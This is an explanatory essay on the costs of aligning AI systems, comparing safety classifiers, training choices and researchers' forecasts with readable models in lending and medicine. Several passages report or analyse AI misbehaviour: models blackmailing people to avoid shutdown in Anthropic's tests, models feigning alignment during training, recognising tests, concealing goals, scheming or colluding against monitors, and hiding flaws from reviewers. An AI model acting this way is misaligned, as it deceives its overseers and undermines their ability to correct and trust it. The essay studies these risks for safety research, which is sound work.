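Fable 5.1's safeguards mistakenly block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch, but more than those of Opus 5, another recent Anthropic model. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 is better at cyberattacks. Better classifiers therefore reduce mistaken blocks, but wider margins for more dangerous abilities increase them again.

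A company can also reduce the burden of safeguards on users by blocking less. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic reduced the model's biology blocks by about 85% to avoid false alarms, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. The figure does not separate better recognition of harmless requests from a narrower definition of dangerous ones. Only better recognition would reduce the burden while keeping the same protection.

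Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November versions. The two models have the same price, so customers pay no separate charge for the stricter safeguards.

### The intended loss in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Classifiers are less useful to a company that publishes its model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the classifiers. The Chinese company Moonshot instead removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

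Moonshot wanted the model to be worse at hacking, so the 9.5-point drop on that test measures a gain in safety. The formula above would count the drop as part of the alignment tax if the test were included in the general score. The real tax would be any loss in abilities Moonshot wanted to keep, such as ordinary programming or finding weaknesses in order to fix them. The safety gain was also limited, because even after the removal the new model was far better at hacking than the previous one, which had scored only 33%.

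### Language models built to be interpretable

The closest equivalent to a credit scorecard is a language model whose inner workings people can trace. In an ordinary network, each unit connects to thousands of others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of these connections to zero during training. They could then isolate the few connections a model used for a simple task, such as closing a quotation with the matching quotation mark.

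These models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability. By Leike's measure, a model that needs twice the computing has a performance tax of 100%, so the tax here is at least 9,900%. The additive models in credit scoring and medicine lost almost no accuracy. They start from a few dozen inputs that people already understand, such as age or income, while a language model has to form its own concepts from text.

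The experiment used models much smaller than any frontier system, so the ratio might differ at full scale. Larger sparse models offered a better balance of ability and interpretability, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of active connections.

### Measuring the cost without a good measure of alignment

A lender eventually learns which borrowers defaulted, so it can compare a scorecard with boosted trees on how well each predicted those defaults. Alignment researchers have no such outcome to check against, so they use tests of safe behaviour, which can give conflicting results. The table below shows how the 7-billion-parameter model performed after Xie and colleagues trained it on the original versions of their three sets of examples.

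| Safety examples | Reasoning lost | Safe answers, average of three tests | Harmful answers, fourth test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 39.3 points | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| STAR-1 | 17.1 points | 98.4% | 17.1% |
| R1-ACT | 36.7 points | 98.4% | 40.0% |

On the first three tests, the models are almost equally safe, and STAR-1 clearly loses the least reasoning ability. On the fourth, DirectRefusal is far safer, and a developer who trusts that test might accept the additional 22-point loss in reasoning. The loss in reasoning is meaningful only alongside a measure of the safety gained. A model that refused every request would get full marks on all four tests.

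An alignment tax of zero can also mean that the training achieved little. In September 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low, because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. If removing the remaining risk requires other methods, the existing measurements of the tax do not cover those methods.

The unaligned baseline can also be uncertain, because companies often release only the aligned version of a model and researchers have to make an unaligned one. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares the cost of safety across languages in four open models with 27 billion to 72 billion parameters. It creates the unaligned versions by removing the one direction in each model's internal calculations that produces refusals. This comparison can measure the cost of refusing, but not the effects of other changes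 made during alignment.

Tests of general ability have their own weaknesses. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study in which 29 of 60 widely used tests no longer distinguished well between the best models, so a real loss could go unnoticed on them. It also cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A difference of one or two points may therefore be due to chance.

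The tests may also measure the wrong tasks. Ouyang and colleagues found that classification and question answering, which are easy to score automatically, made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers did with its models, while writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. A model could score lower on classification and question answering and still be more useful overall, as InstructGPT was.

Alignment can make a language model worse at predicting what people will do. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of base and aligned models at predicting 10,050 decisions people made in games lasting several rounds, such as bargaining over money. The base model predicted better in 213 comparisons and the aligned model in 22. In single-round games, aligned models predicted better about four times as often as base models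 did. Shapira and colleagues think alignment pushes predictions towards how people ought to behave, which works less well when players bluff and retaliate.

This may not be a drawback for someone who wants a helpful assistant, but it is a serious one for an economist who uses a model to simulate people. The base models' advantage also grew with model size, whereas in the tests by Bai and colleagues the small models were the ones that lost ability.

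## Forecasts of alignment costs, tested against the record

Forecasters disagree about whether the cost of aligning AI systems will persist, shrink or vanish, partly because they mean different costs. Experience in lending and medicine supports forecasts that costs will fall for safeguards whose mistakes developers can count, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests. It gives much less support when people cannot check an AI system's work, because lenders and hospitals can eventually check their predictions against who defaulted or died.

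### Expecting alignment to take longer

In *Aligning adds time* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, imagines two projects with the same ideas and computing power. One cuts every corner to build a superintelligent AI. The other builds an aligned advanced AI, hurrying where it can but taking enough care to have more than a 25% chance of success. He expects the careful project to take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. It would need at least three years if the careless project took two, and at least eight if the careless project took six.

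He supports this with examples from other kinds of engineering, drawn from general knowledge rather than measurements. One is that NASA has written almost bug-free code at 100 times the cost per line. His main reason is that engineers don't know in advance which part of a new system will fail, so they have to strengthen all of it. He also expects a careful project to build a second AI to inspect the first, and to wait for people to approve major steps.

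FICO's test shows that a demand for transparency can add far more than 50% to one stage of development. But FICO could correct a bad scorecard and try again, while Yudkowsky is writing about systems that must work the first time in conditions nobody can test beforehand. His prediction could also hold even if costs fell, for example if alignment tripled development time today but added only 60% in 2040.

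*Safety tax functions* describes how the cost might change as a technology becomes more powerful:

safety tax = total investment needed in safety ÷ total investment in capability

Suppose developers must have spent $10 billion on safety by the time they have spent $100 billion on capability, $200 billion by the time they reach $1 trillion, and $500 billion by $10 trillion. The safety tax rises from 10% to 20% and then falls to 5%, although total safety spending keeps growing. Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to peak like this for most technologies, and thinks the peak for AI will probably come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. A few years of decline in the tax would therefore not show that the peak had passed.

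### Reducing the cost and getting developers to pay it

Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, gave no figure for the alignment tax in his talk *Current work in AI alignment*, which appeared in print in 2020. According to the EA Forum entry, he said researchers can reduce the tax by advancing the kinds of AI that are easier to align or by making existing kinds easier to align. They can also get developers to pay it, by persuading them individually or helping them coordinate. According to a summary posted under *AI alignment landscape*, Christiano uses the term only for the cost of making AI try to do what people want, not for the cost of making it competent.

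Competition limits the alignment tax that developers can accept. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike argues that even a 10% performance tax might be too much where customers can switch easily. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had, and more people adopted those rivals, though Leike accepts that other differences may explain this. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarises a formal model by Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and a co-author. In the model, each developer divides its spending between safety, which determines the chance of a disaster, and performance, which determines how well it competes. A technique that improved both would avoid this trade-off.

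Leike thinks developers could accept a far higher performance tax on AI systems that do alignment research, because those systems do not compete for customers. If the research would cost 1% as much as developing the next model, a tax of 1,000% would raise that to only 11%. His argument holds only if the tax does not grow much from one generation of models to the next.

Developers could also save money by using expensive safeguards only where a mistake would be catastrophic, as *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes. The extra cost is:

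share of tasks × (cost multiple − 1)

A safeguard that makes a task 100 times as expensive adds 9.9% to the total cost if it applies to 0.1% of tasks. If the developer can't identify the dangerous tasks that precisely and has to apply the safeguard to 1% of all tasks, it adds 99%. The saving from applying the safeguard selectively therefore depends on how cheaply and accurately the developer can sort tasks.

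Some forecasters expect a lasting cost and still consider alignment achievable. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says a solution need not let careful developers keep pace with extremely incautious ones. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks existential risk from misalignment depends heavily on how hard people try, and that political will for international coordination and significant investment in safety could reduce it to 7%.

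### Expecting alignment to pay for itself

*The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that some alignment techniques make AI more capable. Its main example is training on human feedback. This training makes models less harmful, but the leading laboratories adopted it because it also made the models better products. The post calls its overall case speculative and accepts that developers may still have to trade some performance for safety.

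Commenters objected that this counts training for helpfulness as safety. Suppose a base model completes 50% of a set of tasks, a version trained only to be helpful completes 72%, and a version trained to be both helpful and harmless completes 70%. Alignment appears to add 20 percentage points compared with the base model, but to subtract 2 compared with the helpful-only version. Anthropic's and OpenAI's early studies compared aligned models with base models, so they could not isolate the second difference. The later comparison between Claude Fable and Claude Mythos comes closer to doing so.

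Another commenter pointed out that alignment research can make today's models more useful even if safe advanced AI remains much harder to build than dangerous AI. The negative tax and Yudkowsky's delay could therefore both be real. The post's writers agreed, but said they were looking for techniques that improve safety and capability together, so that even a company indifferent to safety would have to use them. They hope to find some by building concern for others into an AI's goals, an idea that is still untested.

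*Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* (2025), from the company AE Studio, forecasts more firmly that early investment will bring alignment costs down. It compares alignment to solar power, whose price fell from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30, halving roughly every six years over about 50 years. It also lists ten studies in which techniques related to alignment improved performance, but AE Studio chose them to make this case and wants government support for the kind of research it does.

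Solar engineers always had the same product, a watt of electricity, but the work of aligning AI changes as systems gain abilities. AE Studio accepts that current techniques are highly unlikely to be enough for superintelligence. One commenter also worried that companies would claim alignment subsidies for ordinary capability research.

### Laboratory forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Researchers at the laboratories are more optimistic about models whose behaviour people can check. Leike, who had moved to Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that he had never been so optimistic about alignment. Anthropic tests a model by having a second model put it in situations that might tempt it to misbehave, such as an imminent shutdown, and a third score its behaviour. The scores improved greatly over six months in 2025. A few additions to the training data essentially eliminated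 one group of problems, including blackmailing people to avoid being shut down.

But Leike's team had made little progress on hard tasks without clear right answers, despite working on them for much of 2025. He expects many current methods to work less well once people no longer understand what models are doing. Anthropic later raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, which also suggests that good scores on known problems do not rule out other problems.

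Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that developers have so far met only the easy versions of the problem. He worries most about training models on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, and in early 2024 gave this a 20 to 25% chance of leading to catastrophe. His argument has four steps:

1. Such tasks are valuable, so companies will train models on them, and the training will reward gathering money and influence.
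2. With enough of this training, a model becomes an agent that consistently pursues long-term goals.
3. Most agents of this kind have a reason to appear aligned during training, because that stops developers from changing their goals.
4. Training that rewards results then has nothing to correct, and the model can stay misaligned.

In November 2025, Hubinger thought developers had not yet done enough of this training to test the argument. He had lowered his estimate of a different risk, that training on text alone would produce a misaligned model, from 5–10% to 1–5%.

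In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak expects alignment to keep improving with capability, but too slowly for the more serious uses of AI. He sees no single idea that would close the gap and expects researchers to need many rounds of experiments and much more computing, which would be a continuing development cost.

These researchers also disagree about the present. Hubinger and Leike thought people could still understand models' work by reading it. Two months after Leike, Barak wrote that AI had arguably passed the point where reliable human supervision was enough, but that alignment was still improving because models could monitor other models. If he is right, developers have begun the transition that Leike expected to bring back long delays, and have managed it so far. Barak adds that this monitoring works only because models do not yet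 scheme or collude significantly.

### Six conditions from lending and medicine

Six conditions could help a readable model perform as well as a flexible one, or make it more practical for an institution to use the readable model. Frontier systems only partly meet these conditions.

| Condition | Lending and medicine | Frontier systems | Alignment cost it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prediction target | Mostly | For narrow safeguards | Development, delay |
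| Inputs that stop improving | Sometimes | No | Development, delay |
| Outcomes that people eventually observe | Mostly | For visible behaviour | All three |
| Rules that bind every competitor | Largely, within a country | No | Willingness to pay any of them |
| Many near-equal models | Often | Probably for behaviour, not for readability | Performance |
| Years of paid engineering | Yes | For refusals and classifiers | All three |

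Credit-scoring developers can work on much the same problem for decades because lenders keep predicting default. A classifier that blocks requests about chemical weapons also has a fairly stable target. Aligning a general-purpose system has no such stable target, because each new ability brings new behaviour to test. *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* compares alignment to geopolitical stability, which people have to maintain indefinitely. Someone replied there that an automated system able to do this maintenance would count as a solution. Even then, someone would have to pay for the maintenance and check that it worked.

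**Inputs.** Clinical models that used the same short list of facts performed equally well on average in the sounder studies, partly because the list held limited information. Fixed inputs alone don't guarantee equal performance, since TabPFN-3 outperformed older flexible models without any new information about borrowers. AI developers keep adding data and computing power as well as improving their methods. Alignment won't necessarily reduce performance more as a result, and in Anthropic's early tests, larger models lost less ability. But developers have to repeat the tests for each new model and may have to replace the alignment method.

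Users of a language model notice an unnecessary refusal immediately, sooner than a lender notices a default. But they may never notice a concealed goal or a subtle mistake in research, because they lack what Hubinger calls "ground truth", a reliable answer to check against. A lender can wait two years for loans to go bad and still learn from them, but developers could not learn from the kind of final catastrophe that worries Yudkowsky.

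US law requires every lender to give accurate reasons for refusing credit, so no domestic competitor can lawfully save money by leaving them out. No law holds every frontier developer worldwide to the same standard of alignment. Some developers voluntarily accept a loss of capability, as Moonshot did when it gave up some of its model's hacking ability. Binding rules would make high alignment costs easier to accept, but would reduce those costs only if the rules led developers to find less costly methods.

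Rudin's case for readable models relies on many different models fitting the same data about equally well. Similarly, AI systems that behave very differently may be about equally capable. Leike thinks it would be pretty easy to make a malicious version of Claude that was just as capable, which suggests that alignment need not reduce performance much. It also means that a developer cannot tell from a test of ability which version it has.

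Hubinger expects the range of well-performing models to change as models become more capable. A weak model imitates a superintelligent AI badly, so training does not favour that character. A stronger model may imitate one well, and training could then favour a misaligned character that is better at hiding its misalignment. So far, the range has not included readable language models trained with ordinary amounts of computing, since OpenAI's interpretable models needed far more than ordinary ones.

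**Paid engineering.** FICO's scorecards drew on decades of work. Laboratories have worked on refusals and classifiers for only a few years, but with large budgets, and Anthropic has already made its classifiers far cheaper. AI assistants may speed up this work. In an informal poll that Leike reports, Anthropic's alignment managers would have given up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. The smaller team would match the output of a full team without the tools if they made each person 11 to 33% more productive. But capability researchers have the same tools, so alignment's share of the total cost will fall only if the tools help alignment research more.

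### The forecasts as predictions

Some of these forecasters did not say what result would prove them wrong. The table gives each view in a testable form and compares it with what happened in lending and medicine.

| Forecast | Prediction | Comparison with lending and medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | A careful project takes at least 50% or two years longer than a careless one | FICO's scorecards took even longer relative to its flexible model, but FICO could correct mistakes |
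| Christiano | Developers adopt cheap methods by themselves, and expensive ones only with persuasion, coordination or rules | Low cost did not guarantee adoption; hospitals kept a weak sepsis model after a better one came out |
| Leike | The delay before release grows once people cannot evaluate models' work | No close parallel, because lenders and hospitals observe most outcomes |
| *The case for a negative alignment tax* | Safety training raises the scores of a model already trained to be helpful | Additive models sometimes beat boosted trees, but by small margins |
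| AE Studio | The cost of a fixed level of protection keeps falling | Plausible where the target is fixed and developers can measure errors |
| Cotton-Barratt | The share of investment that safety needs reaches a peak and then declines | Flexible models pulled further ahead by 2026, so one decline may not be final |
| Hubinger | Methods that remove visible misbehaviour fail on models trained for long real-world tasks | No close parallel, because prediction models do not pursue goals |
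| Barak | Alignment scores keep rising, but reliability stays too low for the most serious uses | Epic's second sepsis model was clearly better, yet most of its alerts were still false |

Laboratories could test two of these now. They could publish the scores of a model trained only for helpfulness next to those of the finished model, which would settle much of the argument about a negative tax. They could also report how much computing each new model needs to maintain the same protection against the same attacks. If that amount fell over several generations, it would support AE Studio's forecast for that safeguard, though not necessarily for others.

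Yudkowsky's prediction is much harder to test. Nobody can run both of the projects he compares, and a company that released a system quickly might have aligned it efficiently or missed its faults.

### A safeguard people can measure and work they cannot check

A hypothetical example shows why the third condition, observed outcomes, matters so much. Suppose an AI company uses a classifier to block dangerous requests, and tests two versions of it on 1,000 requests that experts have labelled dangerous and 100,000 that they have labelled harmless.

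| Classifier | Dangerous requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 950 | 400 | 24% |
| Second version | 950 | 50 | 1% |

The second version is cheaper, blocks fewer harmless requests and gives the same protection on this test. Attackers will look for requests the test doesn't cover, but when testers find one, the company can add it to the test and measure again. Its engineers can keep lowering the cost much as scorecard developers do, by comparing versions on cases with known answers.

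The company also has an AI system write 1,000 reports on the safety of its next model. Expert reviewers find serious flaws in 50 of them. After more training based on the reviewers' comments, the system writes another 1,000 reports, and the reviewers find flaws in only 10. There are at least two possible explanations for this drop.

| Explanation | Flawed reports before | Found before | Flawed reports after | Found after | Missed after |
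|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reports improved | 100 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| The flaws became harder to see | 100 | 50 | 100 | 10 | 90 |

In the first case, the company can safely spend less on review. In the second, the number of missed flaws has risen from 50 to 90, and a cut in review would look like a fall in the alignment cost. The records contain only the numbers of flaws found, which are the same in both cases.

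The company could plant flaws in some reports and count how many the reviewers find. If they find 50 of 100, the company can estimate that they miss about half of the real flaws. But the estimate is reliable only if the planted flaws are as hard to find as the real ones. Hubinger recommends a related method, in which researchers deliberately build misaligned models and test whether they can detect and fix the misalignment.

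More reviewers would help if they made different mistakes. If two people each miss half the flaws independently, together they miss a quarter, but two copies of one AI model may miss the same half. A commenter on *Alignment is not solved* raises this problem for automated alignment research, arguing that human science corrects itself partly because separate groups make different errors.

Leike's answer is reasonable for the near future. Alignment researchers can read the work of an AI about as good as they are, because it is in their own field, and can have it repeat important experiments. He thinks they need to align only an AI of that level, which could then work out how to align stronger ones. The plan depends on people being able to check the AI's work for long enough, and on its judgement being good where they can't check it.

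### Objections to the comparison

Credit scoring and medicine are a small, non-random sample. They have good records because lenders and hospitals collect data on outcomes, which is the condition advanced AI is least likely to meet. Other forecasters also choose convenient examples. Yudkowsky mostly picked projects where failure is disastrous, and AE Studio picked a technology whose price collapsed. The study of 25 regulations by Harrington and colleagues was broader, but it found that regulators overestimated some unit costs and underestimated others.

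Lending and medicine contain many separate comparisons made under different conditions. For example, boosted trees gained a clear lead over logistic regression on large sets of loans but lost it when defaults became very rare. Such comparisons help to show what makes a gap grow or shrink, but they cannot show how often safety costs fall across technologies in general. Finding that out would require choosing a list of technologies before looking at what happened to their costs.

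A second difficulty is that readability and alignment are different properties. A lender can read every line of a scorecard that treats people unfairly, and an AI system could behave well even if nobody understands how it works. Readability can help with alignment, as in the asthma example, where doctors could correct the pneumonia model's dangerous pattern only after they had seen it. But the accuracy a credit model loses by being readable is a poor guide to what a language model loses by learning to refuse harmful requests.

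Monotonic constraints are a closer match to alignment because they control a model's behaviour without making the model readable. They reduced performance only slightly when the rule agreed with the data, and much more when it didn't. By analogy, alignment should reduce performance only slightly where good behaviour also helps a model do its job, and more where it means giving up a useful shortcut. The analogy applies to specific behaviour that developers can describe in advance, not to making a system trustworthy in general.

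The most serious problem is that a language model may behave differently when it is tested, whereas a scorecard's points are the same during validation and in use. Hubinger describes models that appeared aligned in order to fool the training process. A language model may also recognise a test. Leike reports that Anthropic found training data that made Claude Opus 4.5 more aware of being tested, and that after removing the data it ended up with a model that was both less aware and less misaligned. His best guess is that this awareness explains only a small part of the improvement in Anthropic's tests, though he can't speak for other companies' models.

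Lending offers a partial reply, because banks that calculate their own capital requirements have a reason to game their audits. But in lending the bank, not the model, has the incentive to deceive, and actual defaults eventually expose the deception. An AI system that concealed its goals might leave no such evidence.

Hubinger hopes that researchers can look inside models instead. He argues that a more capable model may get better at acting aligned, but not necessarily at avoiding the thought that it is acting. Such checks could require little computing, since the probe in Anthropic's newest classifier adds almost none. Developers can train that probe on known examples of dangerous conversations, but for concealed goals they would have to start with examples they had planted themselves.
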